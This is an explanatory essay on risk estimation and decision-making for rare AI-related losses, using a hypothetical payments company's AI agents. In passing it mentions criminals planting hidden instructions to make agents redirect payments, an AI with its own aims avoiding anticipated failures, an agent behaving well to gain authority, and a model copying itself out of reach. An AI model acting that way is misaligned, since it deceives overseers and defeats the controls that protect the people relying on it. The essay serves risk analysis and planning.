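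The team also has to decide when to stop writing stories. Carpenter and colleagues' rule is to write another as long as the expected benefit at least equals the cost of writing it and estimating its probability and losses. The benefit includes better estimates and ideas for prevention. It is likely to shrink once the team has written several stories about similar attacks, or once other people start to notice the same risks on their own. But the rule depends on the value of writing about an event nobody has thought of yet, so in practice the team will have to guess, or stop when its budget runs out.

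The total also treats the events as independent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often come in clusters, for example after somebody discovers a new weakness. This matters for the payments company, which would have to close if it lost $120m in a year. If $40m thefts happen independently at a rate of 0.02 a year, the company would suffer three in one year about once in 760,000 years. If instead a gang had a 50% chance of stealing again within the year after each of its first two thefts, the company would suffer three about once in 200 years (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005).

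### Why detail makes a story seem more likely

An event with extra conditions can't be more likely than the same event without them:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$$

People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a test of professional forecasters and planners at a 1982 conference in Istanbul. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The invasion provided a reason for the break in relations, which made the combined scenario easier to believe.

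The same thing could happen with the holiday-weekend theft. "A gang steals $40m by changing merchants' bank details" covers every way of doing it. The full story adds a hidden instruction, a shared file and a holiday weekend, so it must be less frequent, but an underwriter who reads it may estimate a higher frequency for it.

Underwriters also need to know which event they are pricing. The chance that a car bomb explodes on a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday is almost zero, but the frequency of car bombs exploding anywhere in a large American city could be many times higher. A team will leave out most of the risk if it adds up only the exact stories, and it will count the same risk more than once if it gives each of several similar stories the frequency of the whole class. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are enough to judge an event's severity and frequency,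 but don't answer the question. The agency could give every story a one-line definition, such as "any theft of $20m or more through changed bank details", and make sure the definitions don't overlap.

Splitting an event into parts can also raise estimates. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students what percentage of deaths in the United States had various causes. Students who considered natural causes as a whole put them at 58%. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73%. For accidents, murders and other unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

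More than 90% of American deaths at the time were natural, so splitting the category improved the estimate for natural causes and worsened the estimate for unnatural causes. A list of specific events can remind people of something they had forgotten or make them overestimate a risk they were already worried about. The students' answers could be checked against death certificates, but no such record exists for a national payment shutdown.

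Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found a similar effect among specialists. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The probabilities they then gave to the possible outcomes added up to well over 100%, because each outcome had become easier to imagine. Experts who drew on many different ideas usually forecast better than those who relied on one big theory. But they were more prone to this error, apparently because their openness to new possibilities led them to rate each one as too likely.

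Tetlock could see the inflation because only one of the outcomes could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. Annual frequencies of different losses don't have to add up to a fixed number. If underwriters doubled every frequency in the table, the total would rise to $16.6m and the arithmetic would still look correct.

### Whether separate teams would help

Separating the writers from the underwriters should remove one source of bias, because writers who have spent weeks on a story may not want to hear that it is nearly impossible. Carpenter and colleagues see this as the main protection against exaggeration. They assume the two groups are independent but have not tested this. Both groups might read the same news about AI, and an underwriter may hesitate to assign a tiny probability to a story that a respected agency has published.

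Separating the people who write the scenarios from those who estimate their probabilities doesn't remove the effect of reading a vivid story. The forecasters in Istanbul had not written the statements they judged, but they still gave the more detailed one a higher probability. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories because they expect detail to reduce errors in the loss estimates. It probably does, but it could also raise the frequency estimate.

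It would be better to divide the underwriters as well, so that one group reads the full story and estimates the loss while another sees only the one-line definition and estimates the frequency. The insurer could also ask a third group how often it expects any loss of $500m or more involving AI agents at payments companies. According to the table, the answer should be at least 0.006 a year, or about once in 170 years. If the third group gives a much lower figure, the insurer should find out whether the stories have inflated the frequencies or the third group has forgotten something.

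Insurers could test this cheaply by randomly giving half of a group of underwriters the full story and the other half the short definition. If those who read the full story gave higher frequencies, insurers would know that the effect applies to underwriters too. The test could not show which frequency was right. Carpenter and colleagues think the best way to find out whether the whole process is useful is to try it.

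The underwriters' incentives could matter as well. Insurers lose customers if they set prices too high and may be unable to pay claims if they set them too low, but an underwriter filling in a questionnaire about an event that may never happen faces neither risk.

### Exaggerated fears

Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens if a story frightens people into overreacting. They imagine that a regulator would ban or delay an AI system if its estimated losses exceeded a "red line". Suppose the line is $20m a year. The three events in the table add up to $8.3m, well below it. If the underwriters panic about the national shutdown and give it a frequency of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the total rises to $53.3m and the regulator would act. If they had never thought of the shutdown, the total would have stayed below the line.

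The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few previous estimates to offset a bad one. If five rounds had already put the frequency at 0.001 and a sixth put it at 0.01, the average would be 0.0025. The total would then be $15.8m, and the regulator would not act.

In the more hopeful case, the writers are alarmed and the underwriters are calm. As the imagined disaster grows, the underwriters become more sceptical and lower its estimated frequency, perhaps almost to zero. The process then corrects an exaggerated fear that would otherwise have spread. However, Carpenter and colleagues assume this scepticism in their model. Underwriters could equally be too calm. If they lowered the frequency of every very large disaster simply because it was large, they would also dismiss the ones that deserved attention.

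If a regulator's rule counts one story about the end of the world as an infinite loss, any frequency above zero will put the total expected loss over the limit. Carpenter and colleagues warn against such a rule. They also argue that anyone who imagines the worst outcome should consider how people would respond to it.

### Using a story to prevent the loss

A story can be useful even if nobody agrees on how often its events would happen. Carpenter and colleagues look for a point where a different action would have prevented the loss and ask who could take that action. In the subway story, that point is the terrorist's request to the AI model. They suggest a rule under which such a request would prompt security agencies to check laboratories for the materials, watch for attempts to use them, and consider warning transit systems. The payments company has already done something similar by listing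 what could have stopped the theft at each step.

To estimate the frequency, the underwriters need to know whether a precaution is in place. If the insurer asked about the theft before the company introduced a two-day delay on changed bank details, the estimate of 0.02 may now be too high. The insurer should ask for estimates with and without the delay. The difference shows how much the underwriters think the delay helps, which they may find easier to judge than the frequency itself.

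Publishing the stories is also risky because criminals can read them. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with aims of its own might avoid the failures people have prepared for and choose one they have not imagined. They suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for organisations to learn from one another. A company could publish the general type of attack and its estimated cost but withhold the steps.

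### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Spitz and Desbiey, in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, argue against assigning probabilities under deep uncertainty. They say people may be able to list many plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, so any prediction is subjective and perhaps arbitrary. They recommend putting imagination ahead of prediction, and focusing on how large an outcome could be instead of how probable it is. Van der Heijden also objects to assigning probabilities to unique events. Probabilities could cause a practical problem too, because managers who see 60% beside one scenario and 5% beside another may prepare only for the first.

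Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a decision needs weights. A company that can fund only two precautions has to choose which two, and if nobody states a probability, each manager will use a private one. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had written down numbers, they would have noticed that they disagreed, even if none of the numbers was correct.

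Spitz and Desbiey use frequencies themselves when they argue that rare events are becoming less rare. They cite American weather and climate disasters costing at least $1bn, which averaged nine a year from 1980 to 2024 but 23 a year from 2020 to 2024. People can count storms but not national payment shutdowns, which suggests that whether to use probabilities depends on the event. Spitz and Desbiey accept probabilities for a smoker's risk of lung cancer, but treat the effects of AI on society as deeply uncertain. The theft at the payments company lies somewhere in between, because the company can break it into steps and test some of them.

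Some of the disagreement is also about what the probability describes. Dividing 100% among four detailed scenarios would mislead people, because the future will probably match none of them. Planners can avoid this problem by leaving the scenarios without numbers and estimating a range of frequencies for a defined class of events, such as large thefts through changed bank details.

Spitz and Desbiey's advice to concentrate on size works well where the range is widest. Suppose the insurer caps its payout for a national shutdown at $100m. Its average annual loss from the three events would then be about $3.3m if the shutdown happens once in 10,000 years and $4.3m if it happens once in 100, compared with $3.8m and $53.3m without the cap. The insurer would no longer need a good estimate of the shutdown's frequency, but the remaining $4.9bn of the loss would fall on the payments companies, their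 customers or the government.

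## Choosing what to do without knowing the frequency

The payments company must decide by February 2027 whether to launch its agents and whether to pay for the safeguard. Staff estimates of the failure rate differ by a factor of a thousand, and the staff can't collect enough evidence by then to resolve the disagreement. But they can work out how often failures would have to happen for each option to be the right one.

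### The break-even frequency

A safeguard is worth buying if the losses it prevents exceed its cost. Suppose it costs c a year and prevents a share r of failures, each of which would cost L. The cost and the benefit are equal at the frequency

$$f^*=\frac{c}{r\times L}$$

This is the break-even frequency. For the company it is 2/(0.5 × 40), or 0.1 a year. The managers therefore need to judge only whether the agents would fail more than once in ten years without the safeguard, not exactly how often.

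Trials alone would take far too long to rule that out. At 200,000 runs a year, 0.1 failures a year is one failure in two million runs. By the rule of three, the company would need about six million clean runs to show that the true rate is lower, which would take 30 years at the planned volume.

But the staff may not need to rule it out. After the 1,000 clean trials, the uniform prior gave 200 failures a year, the Jeffreys prior 100 and the engineer's prior 0.2. All three are above 0.1, so if the company launches, everyone should agree to buy the safeguard. The underwriters' figure of 0.02 a year is lower, but it covers only theft through changed bank details. If each of the company's eight scenarios happened that often, the total would be 0.16 a year, which is also above 0.1.

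The other two figures in the formula are also uncertain. If the safeguard prevented only a quarter of failures, the break-even frequency would rise to 0.2, the engineer's estimate. If a failure cost $120m instead of $40m, the break-even frequency would fall to about 0.03.

American regulators use the same reasoning when they can't quantify a benefit. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546m to $620m and to bring $265m to $396m in benefits it could price. Sunstein puts the gap at $200m or more on most reasonable assumptions. The rule was therefore justified only if the benefits the department couldn't price, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, were worth at least that much.

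Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, suggests three ways to support such a judgement. An agency can look for upper or lower bounds on the missing figure, or compare it with something that already has an accepted value. If neither is possible, it should state what information is missing and under what conditions the measure would be worth its cost. Sunstein calls this "conditional justification". The company could say, for example, that the safeguard is worth buying if serious failures would otherwise happen more than once in ten years.

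Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replies that people who can't estimate a risk may be no better at setting bounds on it. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat the risk as negligible. Farber also warns against asking only whether the figure is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the managers think there is a 90% chance that failures happen 0.05 times a year and a 10% chance that they happen twice a year. The rate is then probably below the break-even point of 0.1, but its average is 0.245, so the safeguard would save an average of $4.9m a year for $2m. Sunstein's method allows for this, because an agency can use an average as its bound, but the managers would first have to recognize the 10% chance of frequent failures.

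Sometimes the break-even frequency is so high that nobody needs a good estimate of the actual frequency. An article in Slate on American homeland security concluded that the authorities would have to foil more than four major attacks a day to justify the extra spending since 2001. This figure depends on how much damage an attack would do, so *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* sets out a range of possible losses. It also mentions a government-commissioned study that valued a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6m to $7m. Doubling the value of every life would at most halve the break-even frequency, to about two attacks a day.

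### Three options and three rules

The company can use the break-even frequency of 0.1 to decide whether to add the safeguard, but not whether to launch at all. Let f be the number of serious failures a year without the safeguard. On average, the company would make $(10 − 40f) million a year if it launched without the safeguard, $(8 − 20f) million if it launched with it, and nothing if it waited.

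| Average result, $m a year | f = 0.01 | f = 0.2 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without the safeguard | 9.6 | 2 | −30 |
| Launch with the safeguard | 7.8 | 4 | −12 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option is best in one column. Launching with the safeguard is best between 0.1 and 0.4 failures a year, and waiting is best above 0.4. The engineer, who expects 0.2, would launch with the safeguard. Colleagues who started from either neutral prior would wait.

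**Expected value** means weighting the result in each column by that column's probability, then choosing the option with the highest average. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, launching without the safeguard averages $2.6m a year, launching with it averages $4.3m, and waiting averages zero. With equal weights, the averages are −$6.1m, −$0.07m and zero, so waiting is best. Only the average frequency matters, because each extra failure costs the same. The rule is therefore simple to apply, but managers can use it only if they agree on the weights.

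**Maximin** needs no weights. The company looks at the worst result for each option and picks the least bad. The worst results are −$30m, −$12m and zero, so it waits. It would still wait if the gains in the first two columns were ten times larger, because only the worst results count. A company that always followed maximin would hardly ever launch anything that could lose money.

**Minimax regret** is less extreme. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same column. The company picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

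| Regret, $m a year | f = 0.01 | f = 0.2 | f = 1 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without the safeguard | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Launch with the safeguard | 1.8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait | 9.6 | 4 | 0 | 9.6 |

The company waits under this rule too, but only because the person who drew up the table chose a worst case above 0.88 failures a year. With a worst case of 0.8, the largest regrets would be 22, 8 and 9.6, and the company would launch with the safeguard.

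The decision depends on whether the table assumes a failure every 12 months or every 15, and nobody at the company could tell those two rates apart. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but the choice of scenarios then influences the answer, as probabilities would have. A manager who wanted to launch could get that answer by leaving out the worst scenario, perhaps without meaning to. The company should therefore try several worst cases and report where the answer changes.

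### Testing one plan against many futures

Three columns are too few, because the company is also unsure what a failure would cost and how well the safeguard would work. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method developed at RAND for such cases. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best plan, as they usually do.

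1. The people responsible agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how a plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the few conditions that best separate the cases where the plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. The people responsible compare ways of fixing those weaknesses and decide which are worth the cost. If they think of a new option, they start again.

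The payments company could do a small version on a spreadsheet. It tests the plan to launch with the safeguard against three values for each uncertainty: 0.01, 0.2 or 1 failure a year, a loss of $20m, $40m or $120m, and a safeguard that prevents 25%, 50% or 75% of failures. That makes 27 cases. The managers agree that the plan fails in any case where it loses money on average.

It fails in ten cases. In eight of them, there is one failure a year. In the other two, there are 0.2 failures a year, but each costs $120m and the safeguard prevents at most half of them. So the size of the loss matters as well as the frequency, and the company can influence the size.

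Suppose the company stops the agents from paying out more than a set total until a person has checked the recent payments. The delays cost $1m a year, and no failure can lose more than $10m. With this cap, the plan fails in three of the 27 cases, by $0.5m a year. If failures turn out to be very rare, the company will have wasted most of the $1m. The cap also weakens the case for the safeguard by raising its break-even frequency from 0.1 to 0.4. The managers should therefore ask whether they still need both.

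The useful result is the list of conditions under which the plan fails. The plan loses money in 10 of the 27 cases, but that doesn't mean it has a 37% chance of losing money, because the company chose which values to test. It could have made the plan look much safer by trying ten frequencies below 0.01.

RAND used the method with a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 cases up to 2030. In about 120, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Three of the six uncertain factors explained most of these cases, but only when they occurred together: precipitation dropped by at least 10%, the share of it that soaked into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. People who doubted that all three would happen could still agree that the plan was weak if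 they did.

The analysts then changed only one thing, having the agency compare its expected supply with demand every five years and take further action if the gap was too large. This cut the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose this version with some extra recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25.

In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew the government's guarantee to terrorism insurers, nobody could say how often a large attack would happen. Analysts on another RAND project varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most to whether the programme saved taxpayers money: the chance of an attack costing more than $40bn, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards.

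The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the programme saved money across a wide range of attack frequencies. Congress renewed the programme, and Lempert and colleagues believe their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, although they were judging their own institution's influence. Politicians could argue more usefully about what they would do after an attack than about how often one would happen.

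### Choices the company can take back

The water agency did better largely because it could change its plan later. The payments company could also leave itself room to change its plan by first running the agents without the safeguard at a tenth of the planned volume, or 20,000 runs a year. If full volume would lead to one failure a year on average, the company would lose an average of $3m a year at the lower volume instead of $30m. If full volume would lead to only 0.01 failures a year, it would make an average of about $1m a year instead of $9.6m.

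In the regret table, the small launch's largest regret would be $8.6m, lower than that of any of the other three options. Adding an option like this can be more useful than improving an estimate, because a manager who had seen only the other three would have had to choose between waiting and risking the full loss.

The small launch would give the company only limited evidence about the failure rate. A clean year of 20,000 runs would put the upper limit at 30 failures a year at full volume, which is enough to reject the estimates of 100 and 200. But if the true figure were one failure a year, the small launch would still have about a 90% chance of a clean year. The managers might then expand with confidence and lose $40m soon afterwards. They would learn more from the payments that the automatic check blocked, because those are much more common than failures.

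*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a more gradual version in a simulation. A control policy gives an AI system more authority as the evidence about it improves and takes authority away when its behaviour gets worse. People intervened more when the system was unreliable and less when it was reliable, so the policy gave protection without permanently giving up the benefits of AI. But the researchers knew how reliable each simulated system was, which the payments company doesn't know about its agents. An agent that behaves well to gain more access would also defeat the policy.

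A choice can also become harder to reverse over time. If the company dismisses the staff who used to handle payments, it can no longer switch the agents off for a week without stopping the business. Keeping some of those staff for the first year costs money, but it lets the company switch the agents off if it needs to. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, because merchants who move to a competitor may not come back. Some choices can't be staged at all. For example, once a developer lets people download a model, it can't recall the copies.

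### Choosing abilities that help in many crises

A government faces the same problem on a larger scale. It can't control whether AI is launched safely everywhere, but it can choose which abilities to have ready when something goes wrong. Mengesha's earlier paper, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), argues for applying robust decision making to advanced AI. According to the paper, most existing work concentrates on preventing harm, and few proposals address how to coordinate the response to a crisis.

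Mengesha and colleagues tried this in August 2026. Their library of 28 scenarios (one of their charts shows 29) covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They gave the scenarios no probabilities. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target. For example, "contain" combined with "deployment" is the ability to cut off a model that people are already using.

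For each pair of a capability and a scenario, the raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, which the study calls gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government put it together in time, without having prepared?
- Would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

They then give two ratings on three-point scales, one for effectiveness and one for side effects. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects range from money and staff time to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. Each scenario also has a severity level: national, global catastrophe or existential.

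Raters must write down their reasons before they give a score. They must also specify when in the scenario the government would use the capability, because shutting down a model on the first day is very different from shutting it down after it has copied itself elsewhere.

The researchers kept the answers separate instead of combining them into a single score, so a government can apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. They tried five such rules themselves.

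| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is needed and at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
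| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but counting only existential scenarios |

A capability's rank under each rule depends on the share of scenarios in which it counts. In the pilot, getting government institutions to act and taking joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except decisive-only. Under that rule, getting institutions to act counted in only 4% of scenarios (about one of 28), while cutting off a deployed model counted in 32% (about nine), the highest share of any capability.

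Mengesha and colleagues conclude that if most rules lead to the same priorities, a government can start work before it has agreed on how likely each crisis is or how much risk it will accept. They suggest two first steps that require few resources: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist.

The pilot also suggests that governments could improvise very little. The researchers judged that all but one of the capabilities they rated would need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, without substitutes, so a government with 11 might fail as badly as one with none. That conclusion depends heavily on the yes-or-no answers, since a poor substitute may still allow part of the response to work.

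The researchers have good reasons to treat their ranking as tentative. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and a full set would have 1,820 pairs, each with several answers. They did the rating themselves instead of using a panel of experts, and at most two people rated each capability. Many of the answers are informed guesses, because no government has ever tried to contain a runaway AI model. Only seven scenarios are existential, so under the worst-case rule one changed rating can move a capability far up or down the ranking.

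The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all five use the same effectiveness ratings and four of them accept anything that is at least partly effective. If the raters overestimated how much international action would help, international action would rank higher under all four. Agreement between separate groups of raters would be stronger evidence.

Leaving out the probabilities doesn't make the result neutral, as the researchers acknowledge, because types of event that appear in more scenarios count for more, as terrorism did in FEMA's set. Explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. One compromise would be to try several sets of weights and see which priorities remain under all of them.

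The payments company could apply the gates to its own eight scenarios. A payment limit or human approval would help in only four, but an agreement that lets its banks recall payments could help in all eight, if staff noticed the problem in time. That makes the agreement a strong candidate whichever scenario the company thinks most likely. The company still has to check the cost, because the gates don't show how much to spend on each precaution.

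### Losses with no clear limit

The break-even frequency falls as the possible loss grows. If a failure could cost $40bn, the company's safeguard would be worth buying even if failures happened only once in 10,000 years. If it could cost $40tn, one failure in 10 million years would be enough. Nobody can show that a new technology is safer than that, so someone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify a safeguard at any price.

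*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report on planning for AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. It accepts that being unprepared could be disastrous, but points out that people can defend almost any extra precaution by appealing to catastrophe, while its drawbacks are easy to overlook. Rules may favour large companies over new ones or hold back AI tools that defend against attacks, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

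One reply is that losses have a limit, even if it is very high. Suppose losses of about $10m happen once in ten years, losses of $100m once in 100 years, and so on, each ten times larger and ten times rarer. Every step adds $1m a year to the average loss. The average would be infinite if the steps never ended, but the eight steps from $10m to $100tn, close to the world's annual output, add up to only $8m a year. If each larger loss were only five times rarer, the total would be $255m a year, and about half of it would come from the last step, for which there is the least evidence. A limit therefore makes the average finite, but the decision can still depend mostly on a guess about the largest losses.

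Another approach is to compare how much risk each safeguard removes per dollar. Suppose one safeguard costs $2m and halves the chance of a disaster, while another costs $6m and cuts the chance by 60%. The first removes 25% of the risk per million dollars and the second removes 10%. The disaster's size and frequency are the same for both, so they cancel out. An organisation with a fixed budget can therefore choose between the safeguards without estimating either, though the comparison doesn't show how large the budget should be.

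An organisation should also apply the argument to the precaution itself. If delaying an AI system could leave a country without a defence against a catastrophic attack, both delaying and deploying it risk an enormous loss. The organisation can't choose between them just by imagining a bigger disaster, and has to compare how likely the two losses are.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful in many futures. Expertise inside government and the ability to test models would be worth having whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, whereas strict safety requirements in the near term make sense mainly if it arrives soon. A government can choose many measures this way without knowing how frequent serious events are, but some precautions are useful only in a catastrophe. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios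 were all forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployment or infrastructure. That list is short enough for a government to estimate its cost and decide whether to fund it as insurance.

None of these replies justifies ignoring very large losses. Farber lists disasters that American agencies failed to take seriously, including terrorists using aircraft as weapons and a blowout on a deep-water oil rig. An organisation that considers only its usual losses avoids endless spending, but it will be unprepared for events like these.

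### Losses that fall on other people

The payments company's $40m is only what the company would lose. Suppose a serious failure also costs merchants, customers and banks $160m. The full loss is then $200m, and the safeguard's break-even frequency falls from 0.1 to 0.02 failures a year. If 0.05 failures a year would happen without the safeguard, the company saves money by not buying it, but everyone together would be better off if it did.

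The difference can also change the decision to launch. At 0.2 failures a year, the company makes an average of $4m a year if it launches with the safeguard. Including the losses to others changes this to −$12m, so waiting would be better. A fair calculation must also include any gains to outsiders, such as merchants getting their money faster. If those gains were worth more than $12m a year, launching would again be the better choice.

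A company can't lose more than it is able to pay. This one would have to close after losing $120m in a year, so in its own calculation it would count a failure that cost the country $5bn as a $120m loss and ignore the rest, however large. The safeguard then breaks even at one failure in 30 years, compared with one in 1,250 years if the full $5bn is counted.

The simplest remedy is for the company to do the calculation twice, once for itself and once for everyone, and report the results side by side. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making as a method for several objectives at once, so it could be used for this. The directors would at least know when the two results favored different choices. They might choose the public's interest for the sake of the company's reputation, but competition makes that harder. Directors usually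 have some freedom to judge what is good for a company in the long run, so Mengesha and colleagues go too far in saying that a firm with a duty to its shareholders can't alone bear the cost of putting the public first. Their argument does explain, however, why voluntary promises can weaken.

The law can instead make the company pay for the harm it causes. If it owed outsiders their full $160m, its own break-even frequency would also be 0.02. This works only while the company can pay, so a regulator might require it to hold insurance before the launch. The insurer would then need an estimate of the frequency, which would return the company to its original problem unless the insurer capped its payout.

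Setting a limit on scale requires less knowledge of how often serious events occur. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) analyzes which rules give a regulator the best worst-case result when a developer knows more about a new technology and has little reason to reveal what it knows. A fixed tax on risky research, combined with a strict limit on the amount of experimentation, does as well as any more complicated scheme. The developer can still stop early if it discovers bad news, and whenever it wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit is for cases where the developer wants to continue against the public's wishes.

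For the payments company, a regulator might allow 20,000 runs before a review. If the agents failed once per 200,000 runs, the average loss to everyone during that stage would be $20m, compared with $200m for a full year at the planned volume. The regulator would still have to choose the limit, and one set too low would delay a useful service. But it could base the limit on how much harm the public could absorb while the regulator learned more, without first agreeing with the company on how often the agents fail.

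## Forecasting warning signs and setting triggers

A company that starts with 20,000 runs and a review has to decide beforehand what would count as bad news. It can't wait for a $40m loss, and forecasting one isn't useful while its staff disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely it is. But warning signs often come before a large loss. Before the holiday-weekend theft, the gang would probably have tried its hidden instructions on other companies' agents, and some of those companies would have reported it. People can forecast events like that and find out within months whether they were right.

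### Signposts between scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock called for reconciling scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), they thought that scenarios often give too wide a view of the future to be useful, while forecasts give too narrow a view. They proposed writing clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show early on which scenario was emerging.

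Their example was COVID-19. In one scenario life soon returned to normal, and in another the virus lasted for years and undid much of globalisation. Forecasters could not say which would happen, but they could estimate the chance that an effective vaccine would be available by the following spring. If they thought it unlikely, a government should plan for the second scenario. Vaccination began that December, but the disruption continued well past the spring, so this question alone would have been a poor guide.

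Questions about nearer events also suit what forecasters do best. *Limits of Prediction*, an analyst's reflections in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that analysts do quite well when they extrapolate from the present, but that even the most experienced are guessing when they forecast a break from the norm. Questions about warning signs can't help with a catastrophe that has no build-up.

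### From a scenario to a set of questions

A forecasting question should be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides for finance managers, calls this the "Clairvoyance Test". "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. "Will criminals take an interest in our agents?" also fails, so the payments company has to find events that would reveal such an interest.

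The table gives four candidates, with invented probabilities for two possible versions of 2027. In one, criminals target payment agents. In the other, they mostly leave the agents alone, and losses come from mistakes.

| Question | If criminals target agents | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Will three payments companies report hidden instructions aimed at their agents by 30 April? | 60% | 10% |
| Will one of our agents pay the same invoice twice by 30 April? | 40% | 60% |
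| Will newspapers run more stories about AI fraud than in 2026? | 95% | 90% |
| Will the developer replace our version of the model by 30 June? | 80% | 80% |

A question separates two scenarios well if its answer is much more likely in one than in the other. For scenarios A and B and an event E,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals will target agents, or odds of one to four. If three companies report hidden instructions, the odds rise sixfold and the chance becomes 60%. If they don't, it falls to 10%. More newspaper stories, however alarming, would raise it only from 20% to 21%. The question about the developer doesn't help the manager tell the two versions apart, but it is still worth asking because a new model would make the company's trials out of date.

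The forecast can be useful before anyone knows the answer. Suppose a panel accepts the 60% and 10% in the table and gives a 50% chance that three companies will report hidden instructions. To be consistent, it must also give an 80% chance that criminals will target agents. Months before April, the manager who started at 20% can then ask the panel what it knows.

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a larger version at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. They wrote three scenarios for 2025 that differed in how tense relations were between the United States and China and how well the American AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, found statistics for each trend, and asked a crowd to forecast them. About 1,000 people had registered as forecasters, most of them graduate students. For each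 statistic, Page and colleagues compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of past data:

$$\text{trend departure}=\frac{\text{gap between forecast and projection}}{\text{width of the projection's 95\% interval}}$$

The crowd expected trade between the two countries in 2021 to be $142bn below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156bn, gives a departure of 0.9. Trade in 2019 was only $109bn below its projection, but the interval was $71bn wide, so the departure was 1.5 and the result was more surprising. The average departure across trade, visas, public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace was 0.6 towards greater tension.

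Greater tension was a sign of two of the three scenarios, so it could not distinguish between those two. Page and colleagues also wisely chose not to add the statistics into one score per scenario, because that would magnify errors in the choice of statistics. They read the results as evidence against a "Virtually Integrated" world with less tension and more remote work, but a simple sum would have ranked that world first, because remote software jobs had a departure of 5.2 and no other statistic exceeded 1.1.

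The hardest part is knowing which events to ask about. Axios points out that journalists ignored the 2012 paper that introduced the gene-editing technique CRISPR, although the work later won a Nobel Prize. The payments company can at least draw its questions from the steps in its written scenarios and the reasons in its premortem, where someone has already explained how one event could lead to another.

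### What changes if the company waits

A 12% chance of a serious failure doesn't tell managers whether delaying the launch would reduce it. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason why decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, and they recommend conditional questions. The payments company could ask its forecasters for two probabilities:

- If we launch on 1 February, will a $40m failure happen within 11 months?
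- If we launch on 1 August instead, will one happen within 11 months of that date?

Suppose forecasters estimate a 12% chance of failure without the delay and 8% with it. If a failure would cost the organization $40m, the delay saves it $1.6m on average but costs it about $5m in lost gains. Even eliminating the risk entirely would save only $4.8m. If a failure would also cost outsiders $160m, the delay saves $8m on average across both groups, and waiting looks better for everyone combined, unless outsiders also lose from the delay.

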